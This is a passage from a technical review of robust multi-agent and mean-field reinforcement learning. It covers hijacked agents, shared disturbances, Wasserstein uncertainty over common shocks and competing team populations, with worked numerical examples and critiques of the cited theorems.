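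The remaining drop of 0.20 comes from the compromised agents themselves, and no amount of smoothing removes it. Let L be the most that a healthy agent's action distribution can move, in total variation distance, per unit of input change, and let the attacker make a controlled agent always take action b. The change in each agent's action distribution is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{healthy agent, input off by } d: &\quad D_{TV} \le L d, \\
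\text{fully controlled agent:} &\quad D_{TV} = 1 - \pi_\beta(b \mid o).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line does not contain L, because the controlled agent's own policy no longer chooses its actions. If one agent's action changes the team's Q-function by at most B, the performance-difference argument gives

$$J(\pi_\beta) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{B}{1-\gamma}\big[(N-k)\,L d + k\big].$$

Setting L to zero removes the first term and leaves $kB/(1-\gamma)$. The linear team of ten loses exactly this much, even though its agents work regardless of what they observe, which makes their policy perfectly smooth.

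Healthy agents have to change what they do to recover some of that loss, and a smoothness penalty can prevent this. Suppose a reserve robot should step in when 10% of the team stops working. The mean action then moves by 0.2 in $\ell_1$ norm, so the robot's policy needs L to be at least 5 to switch from never helping to always helping. If training has reduced L to 0.5, the robot steps in at most 10% of the time.

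## Disturbances that reach the whole population

A gust of wind pushes every drone in a swarm at once, and ice slows every taxi in a city. Such disturbances can occur without anyone taking over an agent, even when the agents observe everything correctly. Adding agents does not reduce the effect. If the wind moves each drone one metre east, the average position moves one metre east whether the swarm has ten drones or ten thousand.

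### A price on disturbances

Zaman, Laurière and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a standard setting in control theory because its worst cases can be solved exactly. In one dimension, agent i's state moves by

$$x^i_{t+1} = a\,x^i_t + \bar a\,\bar x_t + b\,u^i_t + \bar b\,\bar u_t + d^i_t + \bar d_t + \omega^i_t + \omega^0_t,$$

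where bars mark team averages. The state $x^i$ could be a drone's distance from its target, $u^i$ is its control, and $d^i$ is a disturbance that may be adversarial. The last two terms are random noise with known distributions, $\omega^i$ separate for each agent and $\omega^0$ common to all.

The team minimises a cost, which at each step is the average over agents of

$$q\,(x^i - \bar x)^2 + \bar q\,\bar x^2 + (u^i - \bar u)^2 + \bar u^2,$$

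with a similar charge for the final states. The size of the disturbance is the average of $(d^i - \bar d)^2 + \bar d^2$, which equals the average of $(d^i)^2$. A number g is a viable attenuation level if some control policy keeps the total cost below g² times the total size of the disturbance and the squared noise, whatever the disturbance is. A team with a low g loses little per unit of disturbance.

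Finding a viable g is the same as solving a zero-sum game in which the adversary maximises the cost minus g² times the size of the disturbance. The disturbance has no fixed limit, but the adversary is penalised for its size, as MARTA's Switcher is penalised for each failure. Zaman and colleagues write that they cannot solve this game for a finite team, because each agent sees only its own state and the average. They therefore let the number of agents go to infinity. The result is a zero-sum mean-field type game, in which both players steer a whole distribution.

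This game splits in two. Let y be an agent's deviation from the average and z the average itself. Subtracting and averaging the equation above gives

$$\begin{aligned}
y_{t+1} &= a\,y_t + b\,(u_t - \bar u_t) + (d_t - \bar d_t) + \omega_t, \\
z_{t+1} &= (a + \bar a)\,z_t + (b + \bar b)\,\bar u_t + 2\bar d_t + \omega^0_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The average disturbance appears twice in the second line because it affects each agent through both its own $d^i$ and $\bar d$. Neither line contains the other's variables and the cost splits the same way, so the interaction term in the penalised Bellman equation has no counterpart here. The problem therefore separates into two ordinary two-player games, each as small as one agent's problem. The solution is a linear rule, $u^i = -K(x^i - \bar x) - L\bar x$, with gain $K$ on an agent's deviation from the average and gain $L$ on the average itself.

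### The worst disturbance in one step

With a single step and no random noise, a short calculation gives the worst disturbance. Let m be where the deviation would end up without a disturbance, and write δ for $d - \bar d$. The adversary maximises $q(m + \delta)^2 - g^2\delta^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\delta = \frac{q\,m}{g^2 - q}, \qquad \text{with a net cost of } \frac{q\,g^2 m^2}{g^2 - q}.$$

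If g² is smaller than q, a larger disturbance always adds more to the cost than to the adversary's penalty, so there is no finite worst case. The adversary chooses the average disturbance $\bar d$ to maximise $\bar q(m + 2\bar d)^2 - g^2\bar d^2$, which has a finite maximum only if g² exceeds $4\bar q$. The worst average disturbance is then $2\bar q m/(g^2 - 4\bar q)$.

In the table, q and $\bar q$ equal 1, the deviation and the average both start at 1, and one unit of control moves either by one unit.

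| g | Control of the deviation | Worst individual disturbance | Control of the average | Worst average disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.53 | 0.06 | −0.64 | 0.14 |
| 2.1 | −0.56 | 0.13 | −0.91 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | −0.64 | 0.29 | no finite solution | no finite solution |
| below 1 | no finite solution | no finite solution | no finite solution | no finite solution |

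As the penalty g on disturbances falls, the controller pushes the state harder towards zero, because the adversary gains more when the state is far from zero. The whole game has a finite solution only when g is above 2, so the shared part of the disturbance determines this threshold.

Zaman and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower threshold. They derive the factor 2 in the equation for the average but omit it from the next equation, and the theorem then requires only that g² exceed $\bar q$. At g = 1.5, the theorem would give a controller and a finite cost for the average, even though an adversary who moves the average by $2\bar d$ adds $4\bar d^2$ to the cost and incurs a penalty of only $2.25\,\bar d^2$.

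The thresholds rise with the number of steps because a disturbance also raises later costs. In the same example, the thresholds for deviations and for the average are 1.31 and 2.61 with two steps, and they approach 1.41 and 2.83 as the number of steps grows.

A level g can have a finite worst case and still not be viable. Suppose only deviations matter, and both the starting deviations and the random noise have variance 1. At g = 1.5, the adversary's best net gain over one step is 2.64, which exceeds the limit set by the noise variance, g² = 2.25. The smallest viable level is 1.62. Starting deviations count as cost but not as disturbance, so a team that starts widely scattered needs a higher g.

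### Finite teams

Zaman and colleagues prove that g is viable for a team of N agents if the same condition holds with a margin of CT/N, where T is the number of steps and C depends on the model. The infinite-team controller then also works for the finite team.

In fact the finite game can be solved exactly if every agent sees the team's true average, as they assume. The split into y and z still holds, and the best rule for each part uses only the agent's own deviation and the average. The sole change is that private noise no longer cancels. If it has variance σ², the average inherits σ²/N of it and the deviations lose the same amount. Let $M_t$ and $\bar M_t$ be the worst-case future cost per unit of squared deviation and squared average, and let $\sigma_0^2$ be the variance of the agents' separate starting positions. The game's value then changes by exactly

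$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sigma_0^2(\bar M_0 - M_0) + \sigma^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\bar M_t - M_t)\Big].$$

The correction can be positive or negative. It also holds for an adversary that sees every agent's state and pushes each agent differently, because the adversary's best choice is still the linear rule.

### Learning the gains backwards

The algorithm, Receding-horizon Gradient Descent Ascent (RGDA), needs only the costs that different gains produce, not a model of the dynamics. It works backwards from the last time step. At each step, it adjusts the controller's gains to lower the cost and the adversary's gains to raise it, while keeping the gains for all later time steps fixed. It estimates the gradients by perturbing the gains at random and comparing the resulting costs.

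In the one-step example with g = 1.5, let the control of the deviation be −K times the deviation and the disturbance D times the deviation. The net cost is proportional to

$$K^2 - 2.25\,D^2 + (1 - K + D)^2.$$

Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, simultaneous exact updates give K = D = 0.2, then K = 0.36 and D = 0.31. K settles at 0.64 and D at 0.29, the values in the table.

The backward order matters because a bad controller at a later step can leave an earlier step without a finite worst case. Suppose there are two steps and g² = 2.25. If the second controller is optimal, each unit of squared deviation before the second step adds 1.64 to the cost. This is less than g², so the adversary's problem at the first step is bounded. If the second controller does nothing, each unit adds 2.8, which is more than g², and the adversary at the first step can gain without limit.

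Experiments by Zaman and colleagues fit this explanation. In a comparison using exact gradients and horizons of two to five steps, a baseline that trained all steps together diverged until it hit the limit on the size of the gains, then began to converge, more slowly for longer horizons. RGDA avoided this. With estimated gradients, 1,000 agents and three steps, RGDA's error fell noisily and each gain only came near its target. The experiments measured how close the gains came to their optimal values, not how a trained team performs in a gust.

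The convergence theorem needs a small correction. The total error should be of order √ε rather than the stated ε, because ε bounds the squared error of each step's gains. For example, a squared error of 0.0001 is an error of 0.01.

Wang and Liang (2020), in *Robust Mean Field Social Control Problems*, study an earlier, continuous-time model in which an unknown disturbance acts on each agent. They minimise the sum of all agents' costs, while the adversary's objective penalises the square of the disturbance. They reduce the problem to one representative agent and prove that the resulting strategies, which use only local information, approach the social optimum as the number of agents grows. Their method assumes known dynamics, whereas RGDA learns from costs.

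### Uncertainty about shared shocks

In many applications engineers have data on shared shocks, but not enough to know how often the bad ones occur. Laurière, Neufeld and Park (2026), in *Robust Q-Learning for Mean-Field Control Under Wasserstein Uncertainty in Common Noise*, let the adversary change the probabilities of the common shocks. They keep each agent's private noise fixed. The population's Q-function from mean-field control then gains an inner minimum:

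$$Q(\mu, h) = r(\mu, h) + \gamma \min_{W(p, \hat p) \le m}\ \sum_e p(e)\, \max_{h'} Q(\mu'_e, h').$$

Here h is the decision rule for the whole team, $\hat p$ is the estimated distribution of the shock e, and $\mu'_e$ is the next state distribution if e occurs. The adversary may choose any distribution p within Wasserstein distance m of $\hat p$.

Suppose the shock is −1, 0 or 1 with estimated probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and these shocks lead to values of −5, 0 and 1. The expected value is −0.4. With m = 0.3, the adversary's best move is to shift 0.3 of the probability from 0 to −1. This lowers the value by 5 per unit shifted, so the expected value falls to −1.9.

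The algorithm avoids searching over distributions by using the dual form

$$\min_{W(p,\hat p) \le m} \sum_e p(e) f(e) = \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \sum_e \hat p(e) \min_{e'} \big[f(e') + \lambda|e - e'|\big] - m\lambda \Big\},$$

where λ is a price for moving probability. In the example the best price is 5. At that price the adversary gains nothing by moving probability, the sum stays at −0.4, and subtracting 0.3 × 5 gives −1.9. The equality is exact because the expected value is linear in the probabilities. ERNIE's mean-field penalty also swaps a Wasserstein limit for a price, but there the quantity is not linear and the swap can change the answer.

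There are infinitely many state distributions and decision rules, so Laurière and colleagues round both to a grid. With three local states and steps of one fifth, there are 21 state distributions, and pairing them with 216 decision rules gives a table of 4,536 entries. The table's size does not depend on the number of agents, but it grows very fast with the number of local states. For robots on a 5 × 5 grid, with shares rounded to 5%, there are already about 1.8 trillion state distributions.

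Each update draws a shock from the estimated distribution and moves one or all entries towards the dual target. To find the best λ, the algorithm must evaluate the next state distribution for every possible shock. This already gives it the exact expectation, so when the list of shocks is short, the random draw only adds noise.

Laurière and colleagues prove that the table converges to the robust Q-function, up to a rounding error, if the discount factor is below 1/3 and the data keep covering every entry. The random part of the error shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log T / T^w}$ after T updates, with w between 1/2 and 1. At such a discount factor, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1/9 as much as an immediate one, and all three of their experiments use discount factors above the limit. The rounding error can also be too large for the bound to be useful. With the grid from their first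 experiment and a discount factor of 0.3, the bound allows an error of at least 10, although all values lie between −5.7 and 0.

The experiments are therefore the better evidence. One models banks that can be distressed, normal or well capitalised. The others model epidemics in which a planner orders distancing and the common shock is the transmission rate. The SIS model has susceptible and infected people, and the SEIR model adds exposed and recovered people. After training, Laurière and colleagues tested the policies with either the worst shock at every step or a distribution halfway between the worst shock and the estimated distribution. The table gives the average discounted reward over 20 seeds.

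| Model | Discount factor | Shocks in the test | Not robust (m = 0) | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 0.5 | Always the worst | −5.119 | −3.230 (m = 0.6) |
| SIS | 0.5 | Halfway | −1.089 | −1.080 (m = 0.03) |
| SIS | 0.5 | Always the worst | −1.175 | −1.138 (m = 0.75) |
| SEIR | 0.9 | Halfway | −2.680 | −2.641 (m = 0.15) |
| SEIR | 0.9 | Always the worst | −2.775 | −2.650 (m = 0.5) |

Robust training reduced the losses by 37% for the banks but by only 1% to 5% in the epidemics. Part of the banks' gain arose because the non-robust policy learned slowly and had not yet reached the reward of the exact solution for m = 0. When the estimated distribution was correct, the banks gained slightly from a very small m and lost reward as m grew further. The best m depends on how wrong the estimate is, which the planner does not know.

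### When the agents are not a team

Robust mean-field games use similar mathematics for agents that each pursue their own reward. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) allows the transition probabilities to differ from those in the simulator. An equilibrium consists of a policy, a state distribution and a worst-case transition model. Given the distribution, the policy must be best for a single agent against the worst-case model, and the distribution must stay unchanged under that policy and model.

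The worst case is thus computed for one agent while the population stays fixed, so it can badly misjudge the danger to a team. Suppose the adversary sets each agent's probability of being in state 1 at the next step, between 0.4 and 0.6, and everyone's reward is the share of agents in state 1. One agent's own transitions do not affect that share, so every transition model is equally bad for that agent. An equilibrium can therefore have a share of 0.6, which gives a discounted return of 12 at γ = 0.95. An adversary acting on the whole population would set every probability to 0.4, and a team that started at a share of 0.6 would get only 8.2. Robust mean-field control gives 8.2 because it includes the adversary's effect on the population distribution.

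Wang proves that the same mechanism can prevent an equilibrium of the infinite-population game from being an approximate equilibrium of the finite one. In his counterexample, some player gains a fixed amount by deviating from the equilibrium policy, however many players there are. Independent randomness averages out in a large population, but an adversary can push all the agents in the same direction. The usual error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ holds only under an added assumption that limits how far the finite population can drift from the equilibrium distribution. In a simulation of agents moving around a ring towards a goal, the possible gain from deviating shrank at that rate.

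Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality*, place the uncertainty in the starting distribution. Their agents do not observe the population while acting, so one policy has to serve for every possible start. If the value is $V_k$ when the population starts from distribution k, which has probability $p_k$, the risk-averse value is

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \sum_k p_k\, e^{-\tau V_k}.$$

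If the value is 10 for 99% of starts and 0 for the rest, the ordinary average is 9.9. The risk-averse value at τ = 1 is 4.6, and a higher τ puts more weight on the bad starts. A second term rewards some randomness in the policy and represents agents that do not choose perfectly. If this term is large enough, the algorithms provably converge to an equilibrium.

The numerical results provide little evidence about robustness. In an epidemic game, the risk-averse policy had an average return of −22.165, compared with −22.003 for the best of the policies trained on a single start. In a congestion game, the returns were −3.294 and −3.290, with a reported spread of 0.008. Jeloka and colleagues call their policy robust because its exploitability is zero, but they measure exploitability as the distance from the best response under their own risk-averse objective, so an equilibrium policy scores zero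 by definition. Comparing returns from the worst start would test robustness more directly.

### An opposing population

The disturbance can also come from another team. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) describes a game in which a Blue team tries to reach target cells on a grid and a Red team tries to block it. An agent is more likely to be disabled when opponents outnumber its teammates in its cell. Blue's reward depends on both teams' state distributions, μ for Blue and ν for Red, and Red's reward is the negative of Blue's. Each agent's policy takes the agent's own state and both distributions as input.

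Giving all Blue agents one policy makes the problem manageable, but Red might exploit this by giving each of its agents a different policy. Jeloka and colleagues prove that Blue still loses little if it uses the best shared policy computed on the assumption that Red also shares one. The reward this policy guarantees against any Red team is within order $1/\sqrt{N}$ of what Blue could guarantee with separate policies, where N is the size of the smaller team.

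This is because only the distributions matter. Suppose Red has 100 agents and sends exactly 30 left and 70 right. If the agents instead share a policy of going left with probability 0.3, 30 go left on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the share going left is typically off by about 0.05. With 10,000 agents, it is off by about 0.005. Giving each agent its own policy lets Red remove this random error but does little else.

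The theorem requires rewards and transitions to change smoothly with both distributions, so it does not cover a single Red agent that can block the only gateway. It is also of little use for a small group of attackers, because N is then the size of that group.

The learning algorithm, MF-MAPPO, adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can gain from changing an action's probability. For example, if the limit on the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2, raising a good action's probability from 0.2 increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.24. Each team trains one actor that all its agents share and one critic that takes only μ and ν as input. The size of this input stays the same when the team grows from ten agents to thousands.

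MF-MAPPO trains in simulators with a finite number of agents, whereas earlier methods needed the exact evolution of an infinite population. If agents can only estimate the distributions, a gradient penalty during training makes their policies less sensitive to estimation errors. Jeloka and colleagues report better results than existing methods in battlefield scenarios and in games with known solutions. But the theorem covers only the exact best shared policy, and a Blue team trained against a learning Red team may still lose to a stronger opponent.

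One could model hijacked teammates as the Red team, but Blue's policy would then need to know how the hijacked agents are distributed. The healthy agents cannot observe this, because a hijacked agent looks like any other teammate and they see only the two groups mixed together.

### A shared push and a hijacked tenth

Two attacks can shift a team's average position by the same amount but call for opposite responses. For example, if 100 robots are standing on their targets, wind could push each of them 0.1 metres to the right. Alternatively, an attacker could take full control of ten robots and drive each of them 1 metre to the right. Both attacks shift the average position by 0.1 metres.

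The mean squared displacement is 0.01 under the wind and 0.1 under the hijacking, so a team with attenuation level g has to tolerate ten times as much cost under the hijacking. If a robot fails its task when it is more than 0.05 metres off target, all 100 robots fail under the wind and ten fail under the hijacking. If the limit is 0.5 metres, the same ten fail under the hijacking, but none fail under the wind. It also matters which ten robots are hijacked, for instance if one of them relays messages for the others.

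If the team corrects the average displacement, as the gain L does in the linear model, every robot that still obeys its policy moves 0.1 metres to the left. This fully cancels the displacement caused by the wind. After the hijacking, the same correction reduces the average displacement to 0.01 metres, but it moves the 90 healthy robots off their targets and raises the mean squared displacement from 0.1 to 0.109. A team trained only against shared disturbances would learn this correction.

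The table compares the threats by how they reach the agents. B is again the largest change that one agent's action can make to the team's Q-function.

| Who is perturbed | Channel | Does it matter which agents? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| k agents under the attacker's control | Their actions | Yes | The team loses at most $kB/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Agents with false inputs | Their observations | Yes, unless all are affected | The smoother the policy, the smaller the possible loss |
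| All agents, with linear dynamics | Their states, separately and through the average | No | Cost stays below g² times the squared disturbance and noise, if g is viable |
| All agents, through common shocks | The probabilities of the shocks | No | Learned values approach the robust value up to a rounding error, for γ < 1/3 |
| Self-interested agents with a wrong model | Their transition probabilities | No | Approximate equilibrium, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ under added assumptions |
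| Self-interested agents with an uncertain start | The initial state distribution | No | Approximate equilibrium in a large population |
| A team facing an opposing population | The opponents' state distribution | No | Worst-case reward within order $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the best possible |
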